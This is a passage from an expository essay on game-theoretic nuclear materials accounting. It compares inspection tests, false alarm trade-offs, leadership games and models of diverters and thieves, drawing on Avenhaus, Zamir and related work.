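| 2 | 96%, 7.0 months | 97%, 6.9 months | 97%, 6.8 months |
| 4 | 89%, 5.6 months | 88%, 5.7 months | 86%, 5.8 months |
| 10 | 71%, 5.4 months | 64%, 5.6 months | 50%, 5.9 months |

The detection probability falls for two reasons. First, with ten balances, each period contains a tenth of the loss, but the standard deviation of a balance shrinks only by a factor of the square root of ten. For the 40 kg loss, the shift in each balance drops from 5.0 standard deviations to 1.6. Second, each test is allowed a smaller share of the total false alarm probability, which raises the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.1.

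The detection time hardly improves beyond four balances, and in the third case it gets worse. More frequent balances let the inspector first check for a loss earlier, but each balance is less likely to reveal it, so more of the detections come late in the year.

Leaving out undetected losses makes frequent balances look better than they are. Avenhaus and Frick also use a second definition, which treats an undetected loss as if the inspector had found it one period after the end of the year. The average detection time for the 40 kg loss then falls from 12 months with one balance to 6.7 months with three, but rises to 9.6 months with ten. However, the date assigned to an undetected loss is arbitrary, and Avenhaus finds no natural value for it.

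The proofs don't cover every comparison between numbers of balances. With exact counts and evenly divided flow errors, fewer balances always give a higher detection probability. If every count has the same error and the number of balances grows without limit, the detection probability falls to the false alarm probability α, so the tests become worthless. For other plants, only numerical results suggest that each additional balance lowers the detection probability.

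Avenhaus and Frick advise inspectors to fix a minimum detection probability first and then take as many inventories as that minimum allows. If the minimum were 85%, four balances would meet it in all three cases in the table, but ten would not meet it in any of them. The IAEA seems to have had similar priorities. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement that timeliness in its safeguards is "never given equal importance in comparison to detection sensitivity". The detection times here are also retrospective, because the inspector still acts only at the end of the year. Avenhaus and Zamir call this the static game and analyze early detection in separate, sequential versions.

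### Taking everything at once

The comparison changes if the diversion is abrupt, meaning that the operator has to take all 6 kg in one period. If the inspector uses a weighted sum of the differences, the operator should choose the period at random, with probabilities proportional to the row sums of the covariance matrix. The inspector's best reply is again to weight all the differences equally.

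Giving more weight to one period raises the detection probability in proportion to the chance that the operator chose that period. It also raises the variance of the weighted sum, in proportion to that period's row sum. With the operator's best probabilities, the two effects cancel. (Avenhaus's proof checks only this first-order condition.)

The argument breaks down once the inspector can use any test, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma allows. Instead of a single plan, there are now four possible removals with probabilities q₁ to q₄, and the likelihood ratio is an average of four exponentials:

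f₁/f₀ = the sum over i of qᵢ × exp(M × wᵢ − M² × vᵢ/2)

Here wᵢ is the i-th entry of S⁻¹z and vᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of S⁻¹. The logarithm of such a sum is not a weighted sum of the differences. Exponentials grow quickly, so one period's term can dominate the sum and cause an alarm even if the overall balance looks normal. Avenhaus could not write down the distribution of this quantity even for two periods, so there is no formula for the operator's best probabilities.

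With Stewart's differences and the thresholds from the protracted game, the worst abrupt diversion for the inspector is a removal of all 6 kg in the first year, which the separate tests detect with a probability of 91%. The best test against abrupt diversions must guarantee at least that much, whereas a test of the sum gives 79%. So an inspector who could be sure that the operator won't split the removal should test the periods separately. The best thresholds for that purpose differ from those in the protracted game, and Avenhaus finds for two periods that these best thresholds depend on M, so the inspector would have to know how much the operator wants to divert.

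An inspector usually can't be sure which kind of diversion to expect, but can use several tests at once, each for a different kind. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected such "batteries of tests" as impractical because the overall false alarm probability would get out of control. This is a fair objection to adding tests freely, but the inspector can instead set a limit on the overall false alarm probability and divide it among the tests in advance. In the four-period plant, suppose that the test on the sum gets 2.5% and the separate tests on Stewart's differences share another 2.5% equally. The overall false alarm probability is then at most 5%, and the detection probability is at least 69% for every plan and at least 86% for every abrupt one. Compared with testing the sum alone, the detection probability is ten percentage points lower against the operator's best plan and at least seven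 points higher against a removal in a single period.

### Late removals and uneven weights

If the inspector tests each period separately, the operator benefits from spreading the diversion across periods. Against a test on a weighted sum whose weights the operator knows, the operator does best by diverting everything in the period with the smallest weight, because this shifts the sum the least.

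For example, an inspector who worries most about recent losses might give the fourth year twice the weight of each of the others. The inspector then has a 95% chance of detecting a 6 kg removal in that year. But the operator can instead take the material in any of the first three years, when the chance of detection is only 51%.

A running cumulative test adds up the differences so far at the end of each period and compares the subtotal with a threshold. It includes the overall balance and can still raise an alarm early, but a removal affects only the subtotals from the period in which it occurs onward. If the operator postpones the removal, the earlier subtotals shift less and the last one still shifts by M. Postponing can therefore only lower the detection probability, so the operator does best by taking everything in the last period.

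In the four-period plant, the inspector could give each of the four subtotals a false alarm probability of 1.25%, which keeps the total false alarm probability at or below 5%. If the operator takes 6 kg in the first year, the first subtotal alone has an 89% chance of causing an alarm. If the operator waits until the fourth year, the detection probability is 58%, because most of the allowed false alarm probability was assigned to the first three years, when nothing was missing.

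The inspector's best response is to stop testing the early subtotals and use the whole budget to test the last one, which is the sum over all periods. Avenhaus found this in every two-period example he examined but could not prove it for all values. Avenhaus and colleagues later proved it for cases where the test on the overall balance has a detection probability of at least 50%.

Keeping the early thresholds can lower the detection probability only slightly. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate the effect for two balances of five working days each in a model reprocessing plant, with a loss of 19.89 kg of plutonium and α = 5%. The overall balance detects the loss with a probability of 95%. The running test detects it with a probability of 93.6% if the operator takes half in each period and 92.6% if the operator takes everything in the second. For separate tests on adjusted differences, the probabilities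 are 88% and 99.9% respectively.

In 1982 Avenhaus advised against the running test because choosing the best thresholds seemed to require arbitrary assumptions about the diversion. The 1985 report is more favorable to the test. It gives every subtotal the same false alarm probability and points out that the inspector can then calculate a guaranteed detection probability, since the worst plan for the inspector is always late diversion.

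Simulations in the same report seem to favor tests on adjusted differences. They cover 60 balances of five working days, with no recalibration of the instruments. The operator removes 50 kg of plutonium in one of nine patterns, with losses in 8, 12 or 40 of the periods. At α = 5%, the running cumulative test detects the loss between 6% and 12% of the time. Separate tests on adjusted differences detect it between 25% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the pattern. The best procedure compared keeps a running sum of the adjusted differences and restarts it when the sum turns the wrong way. It detects the loss at least 94% of the time in every pattern.

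These numbers depend on the nine patterns. An instrument's constant error looks like a steady loss, but the adjusted differences pick up a real loss that starts or stops partway through, because it appears as a change. An operator who takes nearly the same amount in all 60 periods produces no such change. The overall balance has a standard deviation of 154 kg, so by the central theorem no test with α = 5% can detect 50 kg taken this way more than 9% of the time.

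### Judging each year afresh

Inspectors have a political reason to test every year by itself. Avenhaus notes that states without nuclear weapons want the safeguards authority to declare at fixed times, such as the end of each year, that no material has gone missing. Avenhaus questions whether a procedure that keeps returning to old differences fits this demand.

Suppose the inspector of the four-period plant tests each ordinary difference once at α = 5%, with a threshold of 2.85 kg, and doesn't consider it again. If the difference is 2 kg in each of the four years, no year triggers an alarm. But the differences add up to 8 kg, about twice the cumulative test's alarm threshold of 4.03 kg.

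Information is lost when each year's books open with the last count, because material missing at that count is left out of all later balances. Stewart's method carries about a third of the missing amount into the next year. If the inspector instead always opened with the full book inventory (k = 1), the last year's difference would include every earlier loss and equal the sum of the ordinary differences.

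Four yearly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also give an honest operator a 19% chance of at least one alarm over the four years, again ignoring the correlation. At this much higher overall rate, the inspector has a 65% chance of detecting the plan to divert 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg. With the same 19% false-alarm rate, the test on the sum would have a 94% chance.

The difference between testing each year separately and testing the total matters more the longer the removal lasts. With yearly tests, an operator who takes 1 kg a year has a 14% chance of causing an alarm in any one year, compared with 5% for an honest operator. Over ten years, the chance of at least one alarm is 79% for the diverter and 40% for the honest operator, so a single alarm is weak evidence of diversion. A test on the ten-year sum detects the missing 10 kg 89% of the time, with a false alarm probability of only 5% for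 the whole decade.

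## How many false alarms should the inspector accept?

The comparisons so far fixed the false alarm probability α, usually at 5%, and ranked tests by their probability of detection. The inspector also has to choose α, and with the same measurements, lowering α always lowers the chance of detecting a real diversion. The table shows this trade-off for the four-period plant when the operator wants to divert 6 kg and the inspector tests the sum.

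| α | Alarm threshold for the sum | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.57 kg | 26% |
| 1% | 5.70 kg | 55% |
| 5% | 4.03 kg | 79% |
| 10% | 3.14 kg | 88% |
| 20% | 2.06 kg | 95% |

As the false alarm probability α increases, the detection probability rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Raising α from 1% to 2% adds ten percentage points of detection, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only one. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ at the threshold, by the reasoning behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For this plant and M = 6 kg, the slope at a threshold of s kg is exp(s − 3). Once the threshold falls below 3 kg, at α = 11%, an extra percentage point of false alarms adds less than a point of detection.

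A value of α is hard to interpret without the time span it covers, since yearly tests at 5% give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over four independent years. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, define each year's α as the chance of a false alarm given that none occurred in earlier years. With that definition, the product formula for the overall α also holds when the yearly differences are correlated.

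The expected number of false alarms also grows with the number of plants. An authority that supervises 100 honest plants like this one, each with α = 5% over four years, should expect five false alarms in that time. At α = 20%, it should expect twenty.

### What each side stands to lose

The right point on the curve depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed diversion. Avenhaus and Zamir assign payoffs to the four possible outcomes.

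| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies | operator 0, inspector 0 | operator −h, inspector −e |
| Operator diverts M | operator 1, inspector −1 | operator −b, inspector −a |

The operator gains 1 from an undetected diversion, so b = 4 means that it loses four times as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds. The operator loses h from a false alarm, where h is less than b. For the inspector, an undetected diversion is the worst outcome, so a and e lie between 0 and 1. Often e is also assumed to be smaller than a, because a detected diversion still means that safeguards failed to prevent it. Both players lose from a false alarm, so this game, unlike the one over the timing of the diversion, is not zero-sum.

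An operator who diverts gains 1 with probability β and loses b with probability 1 − β, which gives an expected payoff of (1 + b)β − b. An operator who complies can expect −hα. Complying is therefore better if

β < (b − hα) / (1 + b)

The inspector has to detect a diversion with probability above (1 + hα)/(1 + b). If false alarms are rare or do the operator little harm, this threshold is close to 1/(1 + b).

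### Solving the game in two steps

Let q be the probability that the operator diverts. The expected payoffs are then

inspector: −q × (a + (1 − a)β) − (1 − q) × eα

operator: q × ((1 + b)β − b) − (1 − q) × hα

For any fixed α and q, a higher β lowers the inspector's payoff and raises the operator's. So whatever the values of a, b, e and h, the inspector wants the test with the lowest β, and the operator wants the plan with the highest. This is the zero-sum game already solved, and its solution is the test on the sum and the removal of 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg. Avenhaus proves that one can solve this game first, for every α, and then insert the resulting curve β(α) into a second game in which the inspector chooses only α and the operator only q.

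The second game has no equilibrium in which the operator's choice is certain. If the operator were sure to comply, every alarm would be false and the inspector would never raise one, so the operator would do better to divert. If the operator were sure to divert, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and then complying would be better, because h is smaller than b. So the operator must be indifferent between the two, which requires

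β(α) = (b − hα) / (1 + b)

The operator does better by diverting at α = 0, where the inspector misses every diversion, and by complying at α = 1, where every operator faces an alarm. Because the curve β(α) is convex, there is exactly one value in between, α*, at which the two choices are equally good.

The operator's q must in turn leave the inspector with no reason to move away from α*. Setting the derivative of the inspector's payoff to zero gives

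q = e / (e + (1 − a) × slope)

where the slope is that of the detection curve at α*.

The table applies these formulas to the four-period plant. Calculating q also requires the inspector's payoffs, and I use a = 0.5 and e = 0.2 as an illustration.

| b | h | α* | Alarm threshold | Detection probability | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05% | 8.06 kg | 20% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 5.99 kg | 50% | 2% |
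| 0.25 | 0.1 | 5.6% | 3.90 kg | 80% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 23% | 1.80 kg | 96% | 57% |

With b = 4, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the gain from diverting. The inspector can set the threshold at 8 kg, well above the 6 kg the operator wants, and will almost never accuse an honest operator. With b = 0.25, which might describe a state that badly wants the material and expects a weak reaction, the inspector needs an 80% chance of detection and has to accept a false alarm probability of 5.6%. The operator's loss from a false alarm has little effect on this probability. For b = 0.25, raising h from 0 to 0.25 moves α* only from 5.4% to 5.9%.

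Measurement quality matters far more. With b = 0.25 and h = 0.1, α* drops from 5.6% to 1.6% if better instruments cut the standard deviation of the sum from 2.45 to 2 kg. If instead the plant has the flow meter that nobody recalibrates, its constant error raises the standard deviation to 3.16 kg and α* to 16%.

The operator's payoffs determine α*, and the inspector's payoffs affect only q. An inspector who loses more from alarms therefore doesn't raise fewer of them. In a two-period version that Avenhaus and Zamir solved numerically, when the inspector's loss from an alarm increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the operator's probability of diverting rose from 6% to 84%, but the false alarm probability rose only from 15% to 16%.

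Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, recount an argument by Tsebelis that larger penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. The same is true here if the inspector has no measurements and raises alarms at random. The slope of the curve is then 1 everywhere, and q is 29% for every b. With b = 4 and h = 1, this inspector would have to raise an alarm 25% of the time, compared with 0.05% for an inspector who has the plant's data. When the inspector has data, a higher b lowers q because it moves the equilibrium to the steep part of the curve. There, a small increase in α would catch so many more diversions that the inspector would want it unless diversion were very rare.

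### Announcing the test

It is hard to say what it means for a state to divert with a probability of 14%, and Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, point out that in practice the inspected party nearly always complies. They address this by having the inspector announce a test and commit to it before the operator decides whether to divert. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader. Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems already work this way, since the inspector tells the inspected party about the procedure.

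Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir proved in 1991 that in the only equilibrium of this leadership game, the inspector announces the test with α* and the operator complies. The operator is still indifferent at α*, but an equilibrium exists only if it is certain to comply there. If it sometimes diverted, the inspector could ensure compliance by announcing a slightly higher α, with almost no increase in false alarms. An even smaller increase in α would always be better, so the inspector would have no best choice.

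With b = 0.25, h = 0.1, a = 0.5 and e = 0.2, leadership reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.093 to 0.011, while the operator's payoff stays at −hα*. The inspector doesn't have to rely on an indifferent operator choosing to comply, because a slightly stricter test makes compliance strictly better, as Avenhaus and Zamir observe. If the inspector announces α = 5%, the operator expects 0.013 from diverting and −0.005 from complying, so it diverts. At α = 6% the payoffs are −0.018 and −0.006, so it complies.

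The hard part is committing to respond to alarms. In this example, about 70% of the alarms come from real diversions in the game without an announcement, but all of them are false in the leadership game, because the announced test deters diversion. An inspector who knows this would rather ignore the alarms, but an operator who expected that would start diverting again. So the inspector needs something that makes the response hard to skip, such as a rule written into the agreement.

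Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, build deterrence into their definition of success. They call IAEA safeguards effective if the state's equilibrium strategy is to comply, and an inspection strategy efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. Their condition for effectiveness separates technical parameters from political ones. In the game here, leaving out the cost of false alarms, the condition is

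1 − β > 1 / (1 + b)

An inspectorate can calculate the left side, which depends on instruments, inventories and α, but the right side depends on how much a government wants the material and how much it fears getting caught.

### Can anyone know the payoffs?

Critics of game theory in safeguards objected that nobody would ever know these payoffs, and that inspectors should therefore stay with ordinary statistics and its two error probabilities. The dispute came to a head in the United States. Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, built a model for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. Their opponent was a thief inside a plant rather than a state, and they treated the conflict as zero-sum. The defender's penalty had five parts:

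penalty = cost of a special inventory + cost of the search + value of the material taken − value of the material recovered + penalty for misjudging the amount

In one application, to a small plutonium fabrication plant, the inventory difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 kg and 3 kg would count as a credible threat. The best fixed threshold was 1.91 standard deviations, which gives a false alarm probability of about 3%. Against this threshold, the thief would take nothing with probability 37%, 0.33 kg with probability 50% and 3 kg with probability 12%. Little more than a third of thefts would trigger an alarm.

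Some of the inputs came from engineering estimates, but others were guesses. Siri and colleagues assumed that recovering all the material was worth 600 times the cost of a special inventory, and that the penalty for the worst misjudgment of the amount was half the value of a full recovery. They then varied most parameters tenfold in each direction. The best threshold barely changed with the costs of searches and inventories, but it did change with the penalty for misjudging a large loss, and it rose in proportion to the amount that counted as a threat. They considered the result reasonably robust. Avenhaus disagreed, arguing that the threshold depended heavily on the payoffs and that a zero-sum game was wrong for false alarms because they hurt both sides.

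Siri and colleagues also advised the defender to draw the threshold at random and keep it secret, since a thief who knows it can plan around it. This advice is nearly the opposite of leadership, partly because their thief can vary the amount stolen and has no option that is good for both sides. Announcing a choice in advance can never help in a zero-sum game. In the game of Avenhaus and Zamir, however, both players want to avoid a diversion followed by an alarm, and a public commitment can persuade the operator to comply.

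A peer review group examined the American work in 1979. Its members concluded that game theory could complement statistical analysis but not replace it, and they recommended developing it further (Lumb, Jaech and colleagues, 1979, *Peek Review of Strategic Analysis of Material Accounting*). Avenhaus complained that the group had judged the approach mainly by the model of Siri and colleagues and had made little use of the Karlsruhe papers, though it listed them. Jaech, a member of the group, later worked with Avenhaus on the 1981 paper about the best diversion plan.

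Five years later, Seaver, Goldman and colleagues (1984) gave the NRC a less encouraging answer in *Strategic Analysis for Safeguards Systems*. They called the payoff function the most serious obstacle, because it would have to express how the public values the consequences of a theft and of the measures against it. They advised against full-scale use of the method, partly for this reason and partly because material accounting played only a limited role in detecting theft. Even a much better analysis of inventory differences might therefore improve safeguards only a little. They still thought a payoff function was worth developing for its own sake.

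### What fixing α leaves open

Avenhaus answers the critics with the two-step solution. Once someone has fixed α, the first game needs to assume only that the operator prefers to escape detection and the inspector prefers to detect. The best way to spread 6 kg over four years is then the same whether or not the state fears sanctions. This is a convincing answer about timing.

The inspector still has to choose α. Any choice, including 5% by convention, amounts to a guess about b, and so about how much states fear getting caught. If the operator loses nothing from a false alarm, a test at α = 1% deters only operators for whom b is above 0.82. At 5% the limit is 0.27, and at 10% it is 0.14. Siri and colleagues argue that ordinary hypothesis testing leaves its decision criteria implicit in measures such as the false alarm rate, which should itself come from weighing costs and benefits.

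The alarm threshold doesn't depend on the amount M, but deterrence does. If 3 kg were enough for the operator, the detection probability at α = 5% would be only 34%, and deterrence would require b to be about 2 instead of 0.27.

The separation also relies on payoffs that depend only on whether the operator diverted M and whether there was an alarm. If the inspector cares how early the alarm comes, or the operator can stop partway through, the first game no longer depends on β alone, and the payoffs also affect when the operator diverts material.

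### After an alarm

The size of h and e depends on what happens after an alarm. Avenhaus remarks that a model with only one test has no way to correct a false accusation, and that nobody would accept such a procedure in international safeguards. A "second action level" must follow, where the inspector finds out whether the alarm was justified. In 1982 there were no precise procedures for it, and Avenhaus made the strong assumption that the prospect of this second stage does not change how the players behave in the first. If a recount can easily clear an honest operator, h and e are small and the inspector can accept more false alarms. But if the operator can also use the delay to put material back or invent an explanation, b falls too, and the inspector needs a higher detection probability.

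In the United States in 1978, following up an alarm could disrupt a plant's operation. Siri and colleagues describe a rule that required a plant to shut down when its inventory difference exceeded twice an approved limit of error, which corresponded to two standard deviations. The operator then cleaned out the equipment, counted everything again and investigated the cause. Usually the plant stayed closed until the new difference was within one and a half times the limit. Too many false alarms would have meant repeated shutdowns and, Siri and colleagues warn, a "cry wolf" effect that makes people stop taking alarms seriously. According to Seaver and colleagues, accounting was more useful for assurance, such as checking whether an alarm from another part of the security system was real.

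With normally distributed errors, a threshold of four standard deviations has a false alarm probability of about 0.003%. For the sum in the four-period plant, this threshold would be 9.8 kg, and the test would have only a 6% chance of detecting a removal of 6 kg. It would deter only someone whose loss if caught is more than 15 times the gain. The IAEA's example of a 1% false alarm probability would raise the chance of detecting the same removal to 55%.

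## What changes when early detection matters and the diverter can stop?

In the games so far, the inspector decides only at the end, and the operator follows a plan set at the start. But an inspectorate would rather learn of a diversion after one year than after two, and an operator who has taken part of the material can look at the first inventory difference before deciding whether to take the rest.

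Avenhaus separates "secure" detection, meaning a high probability of an alarm by the end of the reference period, from "timely" detection, and warns that the two aims can conflict. Timely detection also requires someone to judge how much better it is to find a loss after the first inventory than after the second, because statistics can't determine this. Avenhaus and Zamir assign a number to that difference in a game with two balance periods.

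### The two-year game

Amounts are fractions of what the operator needs, so a complete diversion is 1. The game runs like this:

1. The operator secretly takes an amount m, between 0 and 1, in the first year.
2. Both sides see the first inventory difference, x₁, which scatters around m.
3. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or lets it continue.
4. If it continues, the operator either completes the diversion by taking the remaining 1 − m, or retreats and takes nothing more.
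5. The second difference, x₂, comes in, and the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm.

The operator has no reason to take any other amount in the second year, because the amount it needs is again a critical mass.

An undetected complete diversion again gives the operator 1 and the inspector −1. In the general version of the game, the operator's loss from an alarm grows with the amount of material missing. The inspector's loss shrinks, because a justified alarm does less damage to the inspector's reputation. The game now also penalizes the inspector for delay if the operator took m in the first year and there was no alarm that year.

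### Thresholds on both sides

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that in any equilibrium both players follow threshold rules. In the first year, the inspector raises an alarm if x₁ exceeds a level c₁. In the second year, the alarm level for x₂ falls as x₁ rises. A high first difference makes it more likely that material is already missing, so the inspector needs less evidence from the second.

The shared count strengthens this effect. A counting error that raised x₁ would also have lowered x₂, so even an ordinary x₂ is suspicious after a high x₁.

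The operator completes the diversion only if x₁ is low enough, and the more it has already taken, the higher the x₁ it will tolerate. An operator who has taken 0.9 will continue even after a high x₁, because taking the remaining 0.1 hardly changes the risk of an alarm. One who has taken only 0.1 still has most of the risk ahead and stops at a lower x₁.

### The cumulative test returns

Avenhaus and Zamir first leave out the new elements to see whether the game reproduces the ordinary statistics. Delay carries no penalty, each side's loss from an alarm is the same whether or not material is missing, and the operator must finish any diversion it starts. The inspector may still raise an alarm after the first year, but in equilibrium never does, because waiting provides a second difference. The inspector's payoff therefore keeps rising as the first-year alarm threshold c₁ rises. At the end, the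 inspector raises an alarm if x₁ + x₂ exceeds a constant, which is the cumulative test.

The equal weights follow from how the operator would respond to unequal ones. If the inspector tests x₂ + θx₁ with θ below 1, the operator takes everything in the first year, where removals count for less. But the best test against that plan gives the first year more weight, which requires θ above 1. Starting with θ above 1 leads to the opposite contradiction, so θ must equal 1. Equal weights are the inspector's best reply only if the operator divides the removal as in the static theorem, which means half and half when the two differences are equally precise.

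This is the only equilibrium of interest, except under the extreme error patterns for which the static result also fails. In the other equilibrium, the operator always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm. It exists because a false alarm in this model is as bad for the operator as a justified one, so the operator gains nothing by complying when an alarm is certain.

### What a penalty for delay does

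Next, Avenhaus and Zamir subtract d × m from the inspector's payoff when an amount m is missing after the first year and has caused no alarm. They could not solve the resulting equations on paper, so they solved them numerically. In these solutions, the operator either complies or takes one particular amount in the first year and the rest in the second. The two differences have equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.6. In the cases below, an alarm reduces the inspector's payoff by a = 0.8 and the operator's by b = 2.

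The published numbers are consistent with a standard deviation of 1 for each difference, so the error in one year's balance is as large as the total amount the operator wants to divert. Detection is therefore poor for every d. The last column of the table follows from the first-year thresholds.

| d | Share taken in year 1 | Alarm threshold in year 1 | Weight of x₁ in the final test | False alarm probability | Miss probability | Detected in year 1 |
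|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.28 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 61.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 0.94 | 8.5% | 61.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 10.6% | 59.6% | 8.1% |

As the penalty for delayed detection increases, the inspector lowers the first-year threshold and the operator moves its removal to the second year. The operator doesn't bear this penalty and has no preference of its own about timing, so it is only reacting to the change in the test.

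If the inspector kept weighting the differences equally, the operator would take everything in the second year to avoid the early alarm, as it does against the running cumulative test. The inspector prevents this by giving the second difference more weight. At d = 0.6, the advantage of waiting and the heavier weight on the second difference balance when the operator takes about a third in the first year.

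The miss probability hardly moves because the operator again has to be indifferent between complying and diverting. A false alarm costs it b here instead of h, so the earlier condition becomes

β = b(1 − α) / (1 + b)

With b = 2, β is always two thirds of 1 − α. The false alarm probability α rises by 2.6 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, so the miss probability β falls by 1.7 points.

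Early testing still lowers the overall probability of detection. With the same 10.6% false alarm probability, a test on the sum alone would detect the diversion 45% of the time, compared with 40% in the bottom row, but 8 of those 40 percentage points come a year earlier. Both players are worse off than with d = 0.05. The inspector's expected loss rises from 0.60 to 0.68, mostly because of the penalty itself, and the operator's rises from 0.16 to 0.21 because of the extra false alarms.

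The shift to the second year is stronger when the operator has less to fear. With b = 0.4 and d = 0.6, the operator takes only 7% in the first year. The inspector has to set the early threshold at 0.27 and accept a false alarm probability of 62%, which no real inspectorate would do.

Raising the operator's penalty, b, can make undetected diversion more likely. With d = 0.05, an increase in b from 0.4 to 2.8 lowers the probability of diversion from 87% to 54%. But the inspector also relaxes the test, which raises the miss probability from 14% to 70%. The overall probability of an undetected diversion therefore rises from 12% to 38%. It falls again for higher b, but only to 35% at b = 6.

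### Does the operator ever retreat?

In these solutions the operator never uses its option to stop, and Avenhaus and Zamir explain this by how the inspector would react. Suppose the operator stopped diverting whenever x₁ exceeded some level. After such a reading, the inspector would know that no more material would disappear. An inspector who meant to raise an alarm at all would do so immediately to avoid the penalty for delay.

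The inspector must raise the alarm in the first year, at or before the point where the operator would have stopped, so the game ends before the operator can stop. If the inspector instead let all these high readings pass and raised no alarm in the second year either, it would raise no second-year alarm after lower readings, because the second-year threshold can only be higher after a lower x₁. The operator could then divert safely, so this can't be an equilibrium.

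This argument gives a condition that such an equilibrium must meet, but the numerical solutions don't meet it. The equations behind them compare completing a diversion with complying from the start, but not with retreating. Under the game's payoffs, the diverter often does better by retreating than by completing the diversion.

In the solution for d = 0.05, the final alarm goes off if the two differences add up to more than 1.26. Suppose the operator has taken 0.5 and x₁ is 2, well below the early threshold of 3.28. If the operator completes the diversion, it has a 33% chance of escaping an alarm and an expected payoff of −1.00. If it retreats, it has a 58% chance of escaping and an expected payoff of −0.84.

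Retreat is the better choice whenever x₁ is above about 1.3, which happens 22% of the time after a removal of 0.5. Retreating in these cases would raise the operator's expected payoff for diverting from −0.16, the same as for complying, to about −0.14, so the test would no longer deter diversion. The same problem arises at d = 0.6, where retreat becomes attractive at an x₁ of about 0.97, below the early alarm threshold of 1.72.

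The table therefore applies to an operator that completes any diversion it starts. An operator that can stop is harder to deter with the same tests, because it can take a first portion, see the test result and then decide whether to continue. The calculation even understates the appeal of stopping, because it assumes that an alarm over half the material is as bad for the operator as an alarm over all of it.

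### More than two periods

For two periods, Avenhaus and Zamir prove the threshold rules and the return of the cumulative test. They also prove that no equilibrium has the operator taking one amount, m, with certainty in the first year. If the inspector knew m, the inspector would learn nothing new about it from x₁, and an early alarm would be pointless. The operator would then prefer m to be zero, because the inspector sets a more lenient second-year threshold when less is already gone. But if the inspector counted on m being zero, the operator would do better to take everything in the first year.

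So the operator has to randomize over the first-year amount. Avenhaus and Zamir strongly conjecture that it chooses between only two amounts, one of them zero, and they assume this in their numerical work.

The paper's claims about longer games are all conjectures. One is that the inspector has a threshold in every period that depends on all earlier differences, and the operator stops diverting after a high enough reading. Another is that the cumulative test returns when delay carries no penalty and the operator can't change its plan. The static theorem already covers much of this last conjecture, since it also applies to interim tests, but it doesn't show whether there are other equilibria.

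### A thief who slows down

Later authors have proved more about a diverter who responds to the data, but their models use continuous time instead of balance periods. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) considers an account whose balance fluctuates at random. The account holder doesn't know whether there is a thief, but can shut out any thief at a fixed cost. The thief sees the natural fluctuations and can change the rate of theft at any moment. Every stolen unit has value, and both sides discount the future.

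In equilibrium, the account holder keeps updating the probability that a thief exists and pays for the shutdown once that probability reaches a threshold. One of the paper's examples has a discount rate of 5%, a shutdown cost of 3, and fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. The paper's formulas give a threshold of 68%. The thief takes 0.73 per unit of time when the probability is 10%, 0.41 when it is 50%, and 0.25 just before the shutdown. If a shutdown costs more than about 4, the account holder pays for it at random over a range of probabilities, and is more likely to do so as the probability rises.

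The thief slows down but never stops, whereas the operator in the game of Avenhaus and Zamir faces an all-or-nothing choice because an incomplete diversion is worthless. If every unit of the material is useful, a gradual slowdown seems the more natural prediction. *The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (Ekström, Milazzo and Olofsson, 2022) studies a variant in which a hidden fraudster can take everything that remains at once, and randomizes when to do so.

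Monitoring can also go on without a final date. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, by Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), the inspector keeps a running sum and fixes γ, the average time between false alarms. The thief knows γ and steals at a constant rate of his choice. Stealing fast leads to quick detection, but stealing very slowly brings in little. For large γ, the total loss before detection is greatest when the rate is proportional to 1/√γ, and this maximum loss grows in proportion to √γ.

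If the inspector accepts one false alarm per 100 years on average, their formulas give a worst rate of about a third of the yearly standard deviation per year. Detection then takes 23 years on average, by which time the thief has taken 7.7 standard deviations, even though the inspector has tuned the test to the correct rate. A sequel for observations that arrive one at a time, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), finds that a thief who sets the rate according to γ can make the delay grow in proportion to γ, rather than with the logarithm of γ as it does when the rate doesn't depend on γ.

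In most games with many separate periods, the inspector is limited by a shortage of visits rather than by noisy balances. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger use the time until detection as the payoff in their zero-sum models, so they don't have to choose a value for d. *Recursive inspection games* lets the violator act repeatedly, for example in a series of thefts where the greatest reward comes with the last one, when there is enough material for a bomb. The inspector in that model has a limited number of inspections and can discover a theft only in a period with an inspection.

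## When does a violator act if inspectors visit only some periods?

When inspectors can visit only some periods, an operator who wants to cheat tries to guess which ones they will skip, and the inspectors try to guess when the operator will cheat. These games do not include tests on inventory differences.

The operator chooses when to act based on what it wants. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish "critical time" games, in which a violation succeeds if the inspector doesn't find it within a set period, from "playing for time" games, in which the operator wants the longest possible delay before detection.

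### Two years and one visit

Dresher introduced the classic critical time game in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum on arms control. In its smallest version, the inspector can make one visit over two years. The operator can break the rules once, in either year, or not at all. A visit uncovers a violation if and only if both happen in the same year. The operator notices every visit, so it knows whether one is still to come.

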